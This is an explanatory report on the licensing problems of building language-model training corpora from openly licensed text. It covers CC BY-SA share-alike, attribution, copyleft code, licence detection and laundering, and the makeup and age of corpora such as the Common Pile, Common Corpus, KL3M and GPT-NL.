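Bommarito and colleagues asked the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, how a language model developer could comply with CC BY-SA. The Foundation answered that many AI companies "may not be compliant with the letter of the Creative Commons rules". It expected developers to meet the attribution and share-alike conditions. It also rejected a general notice to customers, the simplest way to give credit, because the notice would have to go to everyone who received the content.

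The reply helps explain why the KL3M developers were so careful, but it has limited legal weight. Wikipedia's contributors license the text, and Bommarito and colleagues point out that the Foundation cannot change the terms on its own. According to Creative Commons, a website's explanation of share-alike never becomes part of the licence, even if the site includes it in its terms of service. The passages that Bommarito and colleagues quote are also about people who receive Wikipedia's content, and do not address whether a model trained on an article is an adaptation of it.

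### The duty to give credit

If a model is an adaptation of its training text, the developer has obligations under CC BY too. Van Oort and colleagues exclude Wikipedia on that assumption but include CC BY text by a great many authors, which raises a problem of consistency.

Accepting CC BY and refusing CC BY-SA is consistent, as long as credit for the model as a whole is sufficient. CC BY lets people give credit "in any reasonable manner", depending on the medium and context, and the Creative Commons primer suggests that a link to the source of the training dataset could be enough. The GPT-NL corpus is public, so its developers can link to it. A link does not solve the problem with share-alike, because it cannot change the terms on which a company sells a model.

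Bommarito and colleagues agree that a general acknowledgement is easy, but they are concerned with crediting the particular works behind each answer. A developer could search the corpus for strings of words that match the answer, but they expect this to need costly infrastructure and still miss some sources and credit others wrongly. They therefore accept CC BY text only where a single body, such as the European Union, can receive all the credit.

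This rule is safer but may require more than the licence does. A model's explanation of photosynthesis in its own words probably contains nothing protected from any one textbook, so no author has a right to credit for it. If the model repeats a paragraph from a textbook, the textbook's author does have that right, and a link to a dataset of several million documents is a poor way to credit them. The choice between KL3M's rule and GPT-NL's depends partly on how often a model repeats its sources.

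The form of credit required also affects the case for excluding Wikipedia. If a link to the dataset is enough, as GPT-NL's rule implies, share-alike is the only reason to exclude it. If each of a model's answers must credit its sources, GPT-NL would have to drop much of its CC BY text.

Attribution is much easier when a system looks up documents before it answers, because it can link to the ones it used. Creative Commons recommends this where possible, and it suits the way van Oort and colleagues expect people to use GPT-NL. It does not help attribute text the model learned from during training.

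### Copyleft code and licences written for models

The same argument applies to software under the GPL. Version 3 of that licence defines a modified version as a work that copies or adapts a program in a way that needs copyright permission. A model falls under the GPL's copyleft terms only if the training needed permission, the model counts as a modified version of the programs it was trained on, and the developer has distributed it.

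Keeping the model on a server would probably be a defence against a GPL claim, because the GPL does not treat letting people use a program over a network as distribution. The Affero GPL (AGPL) is a variant written to close this gap. Anyone who modifies an AGPL program and lets people use it over a network has to offer them the source code. If a model were a modified version of AGPL code, a company could not avoid copyleft by selling only access to it.

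It is much less clear what the company would then have to hand over. The GPL defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making changes to it. For a model, that could mean only the weights, which people can adjust with further training, or also the training data and the software that processed it. A company that publishes its weights but keeps its data secret would have supplied the source under the first reading but not the second.

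Van Oort and colleagues avoid these questions by accepting code only under four permissive licences, but the problem of credit remains. The MIT licence, for example, requires anyone who copies a substantial part of a program to include its copyright notice. Reproducing a long function without the notice could put a model's output in breach of that licence, much as repeating a CC BY article without credit could breach CC BY.

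*Хватит халявы* (Antipov, 2026) describes a proposal by some legal researchers for a Contextual Copyleft AI License, which would mention models directly. A developer who trained a generative model on code under this licence would have to disclose the model's architecture and training data. The researchers want to prevent companies from using a community's code to build closed systems, or from calling a model open when they have published little more than its weights.

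The proposal would remove the doubt about what a developer must disclose, but the licence would still not apply where the law requires no permission. Its supporters accept this, and consider the licence workable under current US law only if courts decide that training is not fair use. The licence would also cover only code whose owners adopted it, so the large body of existing GPL software would remain under the old terms.

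Creative Commons has chosen not to add AI conditions to its licences. Its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) explains that the licences deliberately cover only copyright and related rights, and that an author who adds restrictions may no longer present the work as CC-licensed. A Wikipedia editor therefore cannot put an article under "CC BY-SA, but not for closed models". Creative Commons is instead developing a standard contract for organisations that give AI developers bulk access to their collections, and plans to test it publicly in early 2027. The contract could set conditions on training whether or not copyright law requires permission, but it would bind only developers who sign it. A developer who obtained the same CC BY-SA articles elsewhere would still have only that licence to consider.

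## Which sources are lost to share-alike and to doubtful licensing

A developer who refuses share-alike text loses Wikipedia and its sister projects, Stack Exchange, most independent wikis and many smaller websites. Text whose licence nobody can confirm is lost too. The Common Pile is useful for measuring the effect of excluding share-alike text, because it includes such text and Kandpal and colleagues publish the size of every source.

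### The share-alike sources

The Common Pile contains eight English-language projects of the Wikimedia Foundation: Wikipedia, Wiktionary, Wikibooks, Wikinews, Wikiquote, Wikisource, Wikiversity and Wikivoyage. Kandpal and colleagues list all eight as CC BY-SA. After cleaning, they total 57.4 gigabytes (GB), including the talk pages where editors discuss changes to articles. Wikisource is probably the easiest to replace, because it mostly reproduces older books and documents that a developer can find elsewhere.

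Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, is even larger, at 89.7 GB. Each document is a question with its answers and comments. Share-alike is one obstacle to using it, and access is another. In July 2024 Stack Exchange stopped uploading full copies to the Internet Archive, a digital library, and users now have to log in and download each site separately. The new files lack many older questions, and users cannot download sites that have closed. Kandpal and colleagues therefore combined the last official copies with ones that volunteers uploaded in December 2024.

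The independent wikis come from Wikiteam, a volunteer group that archives wikis running on Wikipedia's software. Kandpal and colleagues downloaded about 330,000 of them with a CC BY, CC BY-SA or public-domain label. They do not say how many carry each label, but most are probably share-alike, since wikis have tended to follow Wikipedia's choice of license. Cleaning reduced the wikis from 437.5 GB to 13.7 GB.

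Some less obvious sources are also share-alike. The Public Domain Review, an online journal about out-of-copyright works, publishes its own articles under CC BY-SA. Three of the corpus's 20 news outlets use the licence too, as do many datasets built to teach models particular tasks, such as SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Open textbooks are a mix of CC BY and CC BY-SA.

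Excluding share-alike material removes much less science and software. In the Common Pile's largest collection of research papers, about 120,000 of the 6.25 million papers (roughly 2%) are share-alike, and nearly all the others are CC BY. For code, Kandpal and colleagues already accept only the permissive licences on the Blue Oak Council's list, so a developer who refuses copyleft has little more to remove.

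### The loss from the training mixture

File sizes understate how much a developer gives up, because Kandpal and colleagues repeated the text they considered best up to six times and used only a quarter of some large, repetitive sources. The table tracks the three main share-alike sources from the raw corpus to the mixture for a one-trillion-token training run.

| Source | Raw size (GB) | Size after cleaning (GB) | Times used | Training tokens (billions) | Share of tokens |
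|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 103.7 | 89.7 | 6 | 134.6 | 13.5% |
| Wikimedia projects | 90.5 | 57.4 | 6 | 86.1 | 8.6% |
| Independent wikis | 437.5 | 13.7 | 4 | 13.7 | 1.4% |
| These three together | 631.7 | 160.8 | | 234.4 | 23.5% |
| Whole corpus | 7,557.9 | 1,838.3 | | 999.3 | 100% |

The three sources make up 8.4% of the raw corpus and 8.7% of the cleaned one, but 23.5% of the training tokens. Removing them leaves 764.9 billion tokens. US patents, by contrast, make up more than a third of the cleaned text but only about 4% of the training tokens, because the developers used only a quarter of the patent text.

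The 23.5% is an estimate because some sources mix licences. The corpus contains 58.1 GB of Creative Commons web pages, which the developers used six times. The loss would rise to 32% of the tokens if all of these pages were share-alike, and fall to 22% if none were and every independent wiki were CC BY or in the public domain.

A source's weight also depends on the developers' judgement of its quality. To set the weights, Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each source that was large enough and compared the models' test scores. The Wikimedia projects and Stack Exchange were large enough, so their high weights probably reflect good results. For most of the smaller sources, the developers assumed high quality.

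Share-alike text is even more prominent at the end of training. Developers often save their best text for a short final stage, in which they make smaller and smaller adjustments to the model. Stack Exchange and the Wikimedia projects supply about 30% of the tokens in this stage of the Common Pile run.

A developer could replace most of the missing tokens by repeating PubMed Central, an archive of medical and biological papers. The run made only one pass over it, but made six passes over most of the other sources that its developers rated highly, which was the limit they had set. Using PubMed Central six times would add about 184 billion tokens, but it would replace encyclopedia articles and practical advice with medical research.

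### Searching the web for licences

Most web pages carry no open licence, so a developer has to search for the few that do. *C4Corpus* (Habernal, Zayed and Gurevych, 2016) reports extracting 12 million Creative Commons pages from a crawl of about two billion addresses, or 0.6%. The software looked for text patterns that usually indicate a licence.

For the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues adapted this search to find CC BY, CC BY-SA and CC0 notices in 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, taken between 2013 and 2024. Hugging Face's *Dolma Creative Commons Common Crawl*, which appears to be the same collection before anyone checked the websites, contains about 260 million English pages. Many are duplicates, because successive snapshots often include the same page.

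Kandpal and colleagues then examined the thousand domains with the most text and kept the 537 where the licence covered all of the writing. The pattern search was therefore at least partly wrong about almost half of them. Cleaning reduced the number of web pages in the corpus from 51 million to 6.9 million.

The search can mistake the licence in a photo caption for the licence of the whole page. If a baker's blog has "Photo: CC BY 4.0" under somebody else's picture of a cake, the software keeps the page, including a thousand words by the baker, who never licensed them. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) quotes Habernal and colleagues, who pointed out that a blog's home page may also show several articles or photographs under different licences.

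The search also misses some openly licensed pages. Many authors show their licence as an image, such as the Creative Commons badge, which a text search often fails to detect. Others write ambiguous statements, such as "All rights reserved / CC-BY". Kandpal and colleagues found no reliable way to automate these decisions and often had to check by hand. Because this takes time, they left out every website below the top thousand, however clear its licence.

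### Reading the structure of a page

The Common Crawl Creative Commons Corpus, or C5, uses a more careful method that checks where a licence appears in each page's code, not only whether the page mentions one. Bram Vanroy, a computational linguist, wrote the software with funding from TNO, the Dutch research organisation behind GPT-NL.

A licence's location on a web page helps show what it covers. A licence in the head, the code that describes the page to browsers and search engines, probably covers the whole page, whereas a link in the middle of an article may apply only to a photograph, or the article may just be about copyright. According to its documentation, Ecosyste.ms' *commoncrawl-creativecommons* ranks licences in descriptive tags above ordinary links and, when the tag type is the same, prefers the head or footer to the body. It selects the most credible licence but also records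 the others and notes any disagreement, so that later users can apply stricter rules.

C5 takes much longer to produce than a pattern search, and it still contains errors. Van Oort and colleagues give the example of a footer whose CC BY notice covers only the website's icons, not its text. The program treats notices in that location as reliable, so somebody has to read the notice to find the problem.

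### The Dutch pages in C5

Van Oort and colleagues wanted no wrongly licensed web pages at all in the GPT-NL corpus. C5's first release draws on seven Common Crawl crawls and contains 2.8 million Dutch pages, with about 2.76 billion tokens. They filtered these pages in three steps:

1. They grouped the pages by domain and dropped domains that did not have CC BY, CC0 or public-domain marks.
2. They kept only pages with the licence in the header or footer, where it usually applies to the whole website.
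3. They checked by hand the domains with more than 250,000 words of apparently permissive text, and kept only those whose licence they could confirm.

This left 37 million words, or about 0.04 billion tokens, roughly 1.5% of the original amount.

Share-alike accounts for only part of this reduction. The first step removes Dutch Wikipedia, which has a share-alike notice at the bottom of every page, along with non-commercial and no-derivatives websites. The later steps discard CC BY pages with the notice in an unusual place and websites that are too small to check. A Dutch museum's website with 100,000 words under a clear CC BY licence would be excluded. The project's usual cleaning then removes poor-quality text. Van Oort and colleagues do not report how much each step removed, so nobody can calculate the share-alike portion from their figures.

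C5 keeps every copy of a page, so duplicates also inflate the starting figure, but they cannot explain most of the fall. Even if every page had appeared in all seven crawls, keeping one copy of each would have left about 0.39 billion tokens, nearly ten times as many as GPT-NL kept.

The result therefore shows how little Dutch text a small team can confirm as permissively licensed if it tolerates no errors. It is a poor estimate of how much such text exists on the web. Van Oort and colleagues have published C5 in full, so a developer who accepts more risk can apply a looser filter.

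### Licence laundering

Even a clear notice that covers all the text has no effect if the person who wrote the notice did not own the work. Redistributing a work under a licence that its rights holder never gave is called licence laundering. For instance, someone might copy a song's lyrics onto a wiki whose pages are all under CC BY-SA. The contributor can license their own comments on the song but not the lyrics, so a developer who copies the page has no permission to use the lyrics.

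Licence laundering can be accidental, but the effect on a developer is the same. Many people do not understand licences, and some uploaders probably believe that anything they find online is free to share.

Software cannot detect licence laundering from the licence notice alone, because the notice may be clear, so the developer has to consider who is likely to own the work. Kandpal and colleagues removed wikis that seemed to consist largely of song lyrics or transcripts. They also excluded a Hacker News dataset on Kaggle, a data-sharing website, because they required the licence to come from the copyright holder. For open-access books, they checked the catalogue's licence against the book itself and kept only books with an acceptable licence statement in the opening or closing pages.

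These precautions also exclude legitimate text. A fan wiki may contain original essays as well as lyrics, and a book may state its open licence in wording the developers did not anticipate. Kandpal and colleagues warn that some laundered text has probably slipped through anyway, because it is so hard to find every case.

Public-domain status can be just as difficult to confirm, because no owner exists to attach a licence. Kandpal and colleagues report in their announcement of the corpus that only a minority of public-domain works come with the Creative Commons Public Domain Mark, a label that software can read. Libraries often give the status of a whole collection rather than of each work, or put it in a website's small print. A work may also be in the public domain in one country and under copyright in another. A developer may therefore have to leave out public-domain books for lack of proof.

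### The Permissive-Washing audit

Ready-made datasets may also carry a label such as "MIT" without the licence text and copyright notices that people must pass on with the work. Developers who download such a dataset cannot pass on these documents if the original publisher never included them. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, use the term "permissive washing" for labelling something as free to use while omitting these documents.

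They started with 1.9 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models and datasets, in August 2025. They linked models to the datasets used to train them and to the GitHub applications that run them. To exclude abandoned experiments, they kept only applications with at least one star and models with at least one "like", plus the models these were based on. This gave 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 28,724 of these, the dataset, model and application all had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD label.

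Jewitt and colleagues used licence-detection software to check each item in those chains for the licence text and a copyright notice. They counted the licence text as present if the software matched at least 90% of it.

| Type | Number checked | Has licence text | Has copyright notice | Has both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
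| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

The gap between the two websites probably comes from habit. Programmers on GitHub usually put a licence file in the main folder, while publishers on Hugging Face tend to state the licence in the page's description. Large companies do this too, and only seven of 462 items from 15 prominent organisations had both documents.

Jewitt and colleagues also tested whether people who build on a properly documented dataset or model credit it. Of 58 links from such a dataset to a model, 16 kept the dataset's copyright notice. Of 2,104 links from such a model to an application, 121 (under 6%) kept the model's notice.

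The audit found text missing from 96.5% of permissively labelled datasets, which does not show that their labels are false. An owner who chose the label "MIT" very likely meant to let people use the dataset, and a court might well accept that as permission. Jewitt and colleagues argue that the missing text makes the permission ambiguous, but they note that they are not lawyers. They distinguish this problem from laundering, in which the label itself is wrong, though a dataset can have both.

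The results also cover only items with a traceable history. Only 7% of the models on Hugging Face have declared training data, and these may be better or worse documented than the others. The audit leaves out Creative Commons licences, so it provides no direct evidence about CC BY books or web pages.

It is more relevant to the task datasets that developers add to their corpora. Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a popular collection of chatbot conversations, has an MIT label but lacks the licence text, and the Common Pile includes a version of it. The figures for ordinary code are more reassuring, since most of the GitHub applications had both documents.

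### The dispute over OpenAlex and YouTube Commons

Developers disagree about how much licence checking is enough, and the disagreement affects a large amount of text. OpenAlex is a free catalogue of scholarly works that lists a licence for many of them. YouTube Commons contains transcripts of about two million videos labelled CC BY. Langlais and colleagues included both in Common Corpus, and van Oort and colleagues took them from Common Corpus for GPT-NL. Kandpal and colleagues rejected both for the same reason they rejected the Hacker News dataset.

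Langlais and colleagues built the science collection in Common Corpus from papers that OpenAlex lists as CC BY, CC BY-SA, CC0 or public domain. They say the catalogue made this possible, because missing licence information had held back earlier efforts. Kandpal and colleagues object that OpenAlex is known to give inaccurate licences. They add that Common Corpus does not keep full licence details for every document, which would make errors harder to find later, though Langlais and colleagues maintain that each item comes with a licence.

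Research on OpenAlex supports some caution about its licence data. *OpenAlex* (2025) describes significant limitations in the quality of the catalogue's records. *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (2024) cites a study in which the catalogue's open-access filter did not always match whether a paper was open access. But open access can mean only that a paper is free to read, so this evidence does not show how often the listed licence is wrong.

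The Common Pile has a similar weakness. Its largest collection of papers supplies 27% of the training tokens and takes its licence information from Semantic Scholar, another catalogue. *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* also describes a comparison of eight scholarly databases in which OpenAlex's records were more accurate and complete than Semantic Scholar's. The comparison did not look specifically at licences, but it makes it harder to justify trusting Semantic Scholar and rejecting OpenAlex. Neither corpus comes with an error rate for its licence information. The developers could estimate one by checking a few hundred random papers against the publishers' pages.

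The choice matters a great deal for GPT-NL because OpenAlex papers provide about 48 billion of its 207 billion English tokens. Van Oort and colleagues accepted no errors in a web collection of 0.04 billion tokens, but they describe no comparable check of the licences on these papers. If 1% of the OpenAlex tokens had the wrong licence, that would be 0.48 billion tokens, twelve times the size of the whole web collection.

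The developers agree that CC BY YouTube videos are acceptable but differ over how to find them. Kandpal and colleagues say licence laundering is rampant on the site, where anyone can upload a television programme and select CC BY. They therefore hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that consistently publish original material, and transcribed 1.1 million videos. This safeguard is reasonable but leaves out honest uploaders whose channels they did not select.

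Van Oort and colleagues produced 6.2 billion of GPT-NL's 36.4 billion Dutch tokens by machine-translating English and Spanish transcripts from YouTube Commons. Their overview describes the transcripts as public domain, but Langlais and colleagues give the licence as CC BY, which requires credit. Translation does not remove a problem with the original licence. If an uploader had no right to share a documentary, the Dutch version of its script is an adaptation that the copyright owner never permitted.

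## Subjects and languages in the text that remains

Text that passes a permissive-only filter comes mainly from governments, companies, researchers and old books. It overlaps very little with the web pages that most developers train on. Langlais and colleagues found that Common Corpus contains less than 2% of the pages from the thousand largest domains in FineWeb, even though it accepts share-alike text.

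The table compares two corpora that exclude share-alike text, GPT-NL and KL3M, with two that include it. The shares are calculated from the developers' figures, which are in tokens for three corpora and in gigabytes of cleaned text for the Common Pile.

| Type of text | GPT-NL (Dutch part) | KL3M | Common Pile | Common Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, court and other official documents | 68% | 22% | 7% | 9% |
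| Company filings with financial regulators | 0% | 72% | 0% | 1% |
| Patents and patent office documents | 0% | 6% | 36% | 10% |
| Research and teaching | Under 1% | 0% | 20% | 14% |
| Old books, newspapers and archives | 11% | 0% | 7% | 44% |
| Code | 0% | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| Web pages, wikis, forums and videos | 17% | 0% | 15% | 4% |
| Sentences made from Wikidata | 4% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

### Council papers and company filings

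Municipal and provincial councils produced 14.1 billion of GPT-NL's 36.4 billion Dutch tokens, or 39%. Government announcements, released government documents, court rulings, parliamentary papers and EU texts bring the share from official sources to about two thirds. Web pages supply 0.1%, and secondary-school teaching materials slightly less.

Even these figures make the Dutch text look more varied than it is. Software produced 7.5 billion of the tokens by translating foreign video transcripts and turning database entries into sentences. Without this material, official documents make up 85% of the Dutch text. Van Oort and colleagues also did not remove duplicates across collections, and they warn that the three largest official collections, which supply more than half of the Dutch tokens, may contain the same document several times.

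The English part of GPT-NL's training data has a very different mix of sources from the Dutch part, although the same licence rule applies to both. About 76% of its 207 billion tokens come from old books and newspapers, 23% from research papers, and less than 1% from official documents. The developers took most of the English text from existing collections, but they had to ask public bodies and archives for much of the Dutch text.

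In KL3M, about 975 billion of an estimated 1,348 billion tokens come from filings with the US securities regulator, such as the annual reports that companies have to publish for investors. US federal publications add 11%, court documents 7%, patents 6% and the EU's Official Journal 4%. About 96% of the text comes from American sources. Bommarito and colleagues extrapolated the token counts from a sample of 57.8 million documents, so the shares are approximate.

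Companies wrote most of the text in KL3M, so Kandpal and colleagues are not quite right that it consists almost entirely of government documents. They attribute this makeup to KL3M's exclusion of CC BY-SA text, but excluding share-alike text does not by itself produce such a narrow corpus. If a developer removed the three main share-alike sources from the Common Pile's training mixture, research papers would supply 45% of the remaining tokens, code and discussions among programmers 26%, and official documents and patents only 11%.

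KL3M is narrow mainly because its stricter rule on CC BY excludes research papers by many different authors. Bommarito and colleagues also started with 16 of the hundreds of sources they evaluated, so a later version could be broader.

Common Corpus is more varied, but its variety depends less on share-alike text than one might expect. Less than 4% of its two trillion tokens are labelled CC BY-SA, while 57% are public domain. A developer who removed the share-alike text would keep nearly all the tokens but lose Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. The corpus's "web" collection contains only those two sites, Wikisource and a set of YouTube transcripts, because Langlais and colleagues have left ordinary web pages for later.

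### Why official text is free and everyday text is not

Copyright applies automatically, so a text becomes free to use only if the law makes an exception or somebody decides to license it. Governments, courts and research funders often have a reason to make text free to use, but most people who write about their daily lives do not.

Much of the text in these corpora is available because its authors had to publish it to get something in return. An inventor who wants a patent must let the patent office publish a description of the invention. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must disclose its finances, and a scientist may have to publish under an open licence to receive a grant. The rules or the publisher's terms usually allow reuse in these cases, even when the text remains under copyright.

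Somebody who writes a blog about growing tomatoes gains nothing by adding a CC BY notice and has probably never considered it. Without the notice, the blog is under full copyright, even if its author would be happy for anyone to use it. A licence filter therefore selects for institutions with a publishing policy and does little to identify the writers who would object to training.

The selection also affects which kinds of research remain. Kandpal and colleagues report that medicine accounts for 39% of the papers in the Common Pile's largest collection and biology for 24%, though a paper can belong to several fields. History, law, philosophy and art each account for about half a percent. Funders' rules explain only part of medicine's share, because medical researchers also publish a great deal.

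Programmers and wiki contributors are the main exceptions, because many of them choose open licences without being required to. A permissive-only rule keeps much of the programmers' work but excludes most wiki text.

### News, fiction and informal writing

News is almost absent from the Common Pile, at 0.25 GB out of 1,838 GB of cleaned text. The outlets include Global Voices, the Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service, the Iranian news agency Tasnim and several fact-checking sites, but no major English-language newspaper. They hardly give a balanced account of world events, even before a developer removes those with share-alike licenses.

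Recent fiction is scarce because novelists and publishers normally keep their copyright. Old novels are plentiful, and Langlais and colleagues argue that these can teach a model a more varied style than web text. They cite an analysis of a million ChatGPT conversations in which over 30% of requests involved creative writing, such as stories, role-play or poems. Nineteenth-century fiction may help with plot and description, but it is less useful for modern scenes, such as two teenagers texting each other.

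Kandpal and colleagues say their corpus covers personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sport poorly, and they suspect that this lowers its scores on tests of common sense. Its only dedicated cookery source, a recipe site called Foodista, is 0.08 GB. The corpus probably still includes some everyday writing from the websites whose licences they confirmed by hand.

Informal conversation is easier to find, but most of it is about computers. Without Stack Exchange, the largest conversational sources in the Common Pile are programmers' discussions of code on GitHub and chat logs from users of the Ubuntu operating system. YouTube transcripts include reviews, vlogs and tutorials on many subjects, but they make up only 1% of the cleaned text.

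Linguists have already collected conversational text in Dutch, but companies cannot freely use it. The Corpus Gesproken Nederlands contains about 9 million words of transcribed speech from many dialects and settings, and Lassy Large contains about 700 million words of written Dutch. According to van Oort and colleagues, both restrict commercial reuse, though companies can use subsets of them.

### Why smaller languages lose more

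A permissive-only rule disadvantages Dutch more than English, partly because scientists everywhere publish in English. Nearly 85% of the documents in Common Corpus's science collection are in English. GPT-NL's main collection of research papers has 48 billion English tokens and 0.06 billion Dutch ones. Research papers are the largest supply of recent CC BY prose, but they barely benefit a Dutch-language model unless it can apply what it learns from English text to Dutch.

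Creative Commons web pages also contain far less text in smaller languages than in English. Before any checks on which licences apply, C5, the collection of such pages that van Oort and colleagues filtered for GPT-NL, contains 87.5 billion English tokens, 2.8 billion Dutch and 0.2 billion Frisian. Developers who check only the largest websites by hand are left with even less text in the smaller languages, because fewer websites in those languages are large enough to be checked.

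German is in a better position than Dutch. *The German Commons* (Gienapp and Schlatt, 2025) contains 154.56 billion tokens of openly licensed German text from 41 sources, covering law, science, culture, politics, news, economics and the web. This is over four times GPT-NL's Dutch total, though open licences can include share-alike terms. Gienapp and Schlatt still describe openly licensed text outside English as "critically scarce".

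The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much free text a language has. The table gives some examples from Common Corpus.

| Language | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|
| English | 968.8 |
| French | 275.4 |
| German | 112.1 |
| Latin | 36.0 |
| Dutch | 8.1 |
| Maltese | 3.6 |
| Chinese | 2.2 |
| Hindi | 0.5 |

Latin has more than four times as many tokens as Dutch because libraries hold so many old Latin books. Maltese has nearly eight times as many tokens as Hindi, although Maltese has about half a million speakers and Hindi has hundreds of millions. The most likely reason is that the EU publishes its laws in all 24 of its official languages, including Maltese. A model could learn a good deal of Maltese from this text, but it would be the language of legislation on subjects such as fishing quotas and customs rules.

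Langlais and colleagues collected old books and newspapers only from institutions in the United States and the EU, so the table does not show how much free Hindi or Chinese text exists. They also identified languages with software, which can make mistakes, especially with badly scanned text.

### National laws and library policies

US federal documents are free of copyright from the start, which gives English a large supply of text that no other language has. KL3M includes food safety advice from the US Department of Agriculture, for example. If a British ministry published similar advice, the Crown would normally own the copyright, and a developer would have to check the licence. UK legislation makes up only 0.2% of KL3M.

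Some British public text is still usable. The Common Pile includes 9.6 GB of parliamentary debates under the Open Parliament License, which Kandpal and colleagues consider similar to CC BY. But developers looking for free official text in English will mostly find American text. A model trained on it for British users would probably answer questions about US securities law better than questions about British planning permission.

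Library policy can matter as much as copyright law. France's national library lets people download entire collections, and Common Corpus contains about 204 billion tokens of old French books and newspapers. That is about 75 times the 2.7 billion tokens in the equivalent Dutch collection, a much larger ratio than that of French speakers to Dutch speakers.

For GPT-NL, van Oort and colleagues avoided part of this problem by working directly with Dutch institutions. The Open State Foundation collected public records for them from sources whose owners had explicitly allowed it. The developers also used text-recognition software to turn the Utrecht archive's scans into text. A commercial company could do the same, but it would take much longer than downloading a web corpus.

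### The strengths of official and scholarly text

Bommarito and colleagues see the composition of their corpus as an advantage. They argue that government documents are more reliable than much of the web because experts have often reviewed them, and that models learn technical vocabulary and step-by-step procedures from them. Their examples include geological surveys, methods for testing vitamins and a 1951 handbook for loggers. Official text covers more subjects than many people might expect, but its style is nearly always formal.

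The documents are also long, which should help a model learn to follow an argument over many pages. In a sample of about 44 million KL3M documents, 17.5% have at least 8,000 tokens and more than 200,000 documents exceed 100,000 tokens. Patents are especially long, with a median of 8,925 tokens. Bommarito and colleagues say their documents are longer on average than those in most web corpora, but give no figures for comparison.

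The argument about accuracy applies to only part of KL3M. Company filings make up 72% of it, and although companies can be punished for false statements, they also want to impress investors. Court records contain the claims of both sides, and at least one side is often wrong. A patent may describe an invention that never worked. These texts are probably still more carefully written than the average web page, but a developer should not assume that every claim in them has been checked.

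Official text is also repetitive. Langlais and colleagues found less varied wording in their government collection than in the others, and van Oort and colleagues note that Dutch court rulings share section titles and often begin and end in similar ways. After many rulings on the same subject, such as unpaid rent, a model therefore learns less from another one than its length suggests.

Van Oort and colleagues give another reason to prefer edited sources: these contain less abuse and prejudice than places like Reddit. They are not consistent about this, because they also include archives that contain a lot of harmful language but reveal something about Dutch history. They recommend that other developers inspect that material before using it.

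How useful official text is depends on what the model is for. A corpus full of council papers may work well for a Dutch ministry that wants to summarise such papers, but a company that wants a chatbot to discuss last night's football would need other text. Van Oort and colleagues acknowledge that their public corpus contains relatively little recent information about the world.

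## How old the remaining text is

Copyright keeps books and newspapers out of the public domain for most of a century, while governments and scientists release new, freely usable text every day. A corpus built from both has plenty of writing from before about 1930 and from the last twenty years or so, but much less from the decades between.

### The moving date line

Copyright in works published in the United States before 1978 lasts up to 95 years and always runs to the end of a calendar year. For example, a book published on 15 March 1923 entered the public domain on 1 January 2019 (Cornell University, 2005). Works from 1930 entered it on 1 January 2026, so in 2026 a developer can use anything published in the United States before 1931. Another year's worth of works follows each January (Tucker, *Lifecycle of Copyright*, US Copyright Office, 2025).

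No books entered the U.S. public domain through expiry for more than twenty years before 2019, because Congress had extended copyright terms. The New York Public Library's *U.S. Copyright History 1923–1964* (2019) traces what happened to a book from 1923, which originally had at most two terms of 28 years. Congress lengthened the total to 75 years shortly before the second term ran out, and then to 95 years in 1998, when the book was again about to enter the public domain.

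Some newer books are already in the public domain. Copyright in books published up to 1963 expired after 28 years unless the owner renewed it, and the later edition of the Cornell University chart still lists unrenewed works as public domain. But to use a cookbook from 1955, a developer has to show that nobody renewed its copyright, which means searching old records title by title. Kandpal and colleagues avoided this search for one of the Common Pile's main book collections by keeping US books published before 1929, the safe cutoff when they gathered the collection in 2024. Works from 1964 to 1977 did not lose protection through non-renewal, so a book published with a copyright notice in 1964 stays protected until the end of 2059.

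In the European Union, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, so the publication date alone does not show whether a text is in the public domain. Thomas Mann published *Buddenbrooks* in 1901 but lived until 1955, and the German text entered the public domain in the EU only in 2026. A library that wants to release a million pages would need the date of death of every contributor, including obscure journalists. It can avoid this research by releasing only texts published before a cutoff date. The cutoff has to be very early because, if a writer publishes at 20 and dies at 90, the copyright lasts 140 years from publication.

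That may explain why the Dutch text in Common Corpus is so old. Van Oort and colleagues describe it as mostly 140-year-old material from the Royal Library. For GPT-NL, they also obtained text from Dutch archives, where every work is at least 100 years old and many are several decades older.

A date rule also depends on accurate catalogues. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model only on text from 1913 or earlier, mostly books from Harvard's library, but the finished model could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced the leak to journals, whose catalogue date may be the year the series began rather than the year of the volume. A developer who used the same date to judge copyright could include volumes that are still protected.

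### The gap between old and recent text

The table gives the dates of some of the main sources in the Common Pile and GPT-NL.

| Source | Corpus | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| US books digitised for HathiTrust libraries | Common Pile | Before 1929 |
| Dutch archives | GPT-NL | At least 100 years old |
| US court decisions | Common Pile | The last 365 years |
| US patents | Common Pile | From 1782 |
| UK House of Commons debates | Common Pile | From 1918 |
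| Largest collection of research papers | Common Pile | 1970 to October 2024 |
| Ubuntu chat logs | Common Pile | 2004 to March 2025 |
| Discussions of code on GitHub | Common Pile | From 2011 |
| Creative Commons web pages | Common Pile | Crawls from 2013 to 2024 |

Courts, parliaments and patent offices kept publishing throughout the twentieth century, so some text from the gap is available. But a model's training text from the 1950s would be mainly court cases, parliamentary debates and patents, with few of the novels, magazines and newspapers that people read at the time. The model can still learn about the period from later text, such as a 2015 research paper that discusses the Suez crisis.

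The gap will shrink slowly from the old end as the US public-domain cutoff advances. Until the late 2040s, the newest books to come out of copyright will generally be 95 years old, unless Congress changes the term again. After that, some newer books will start to enter the public domain, because US copyright in books written since 1978 normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.

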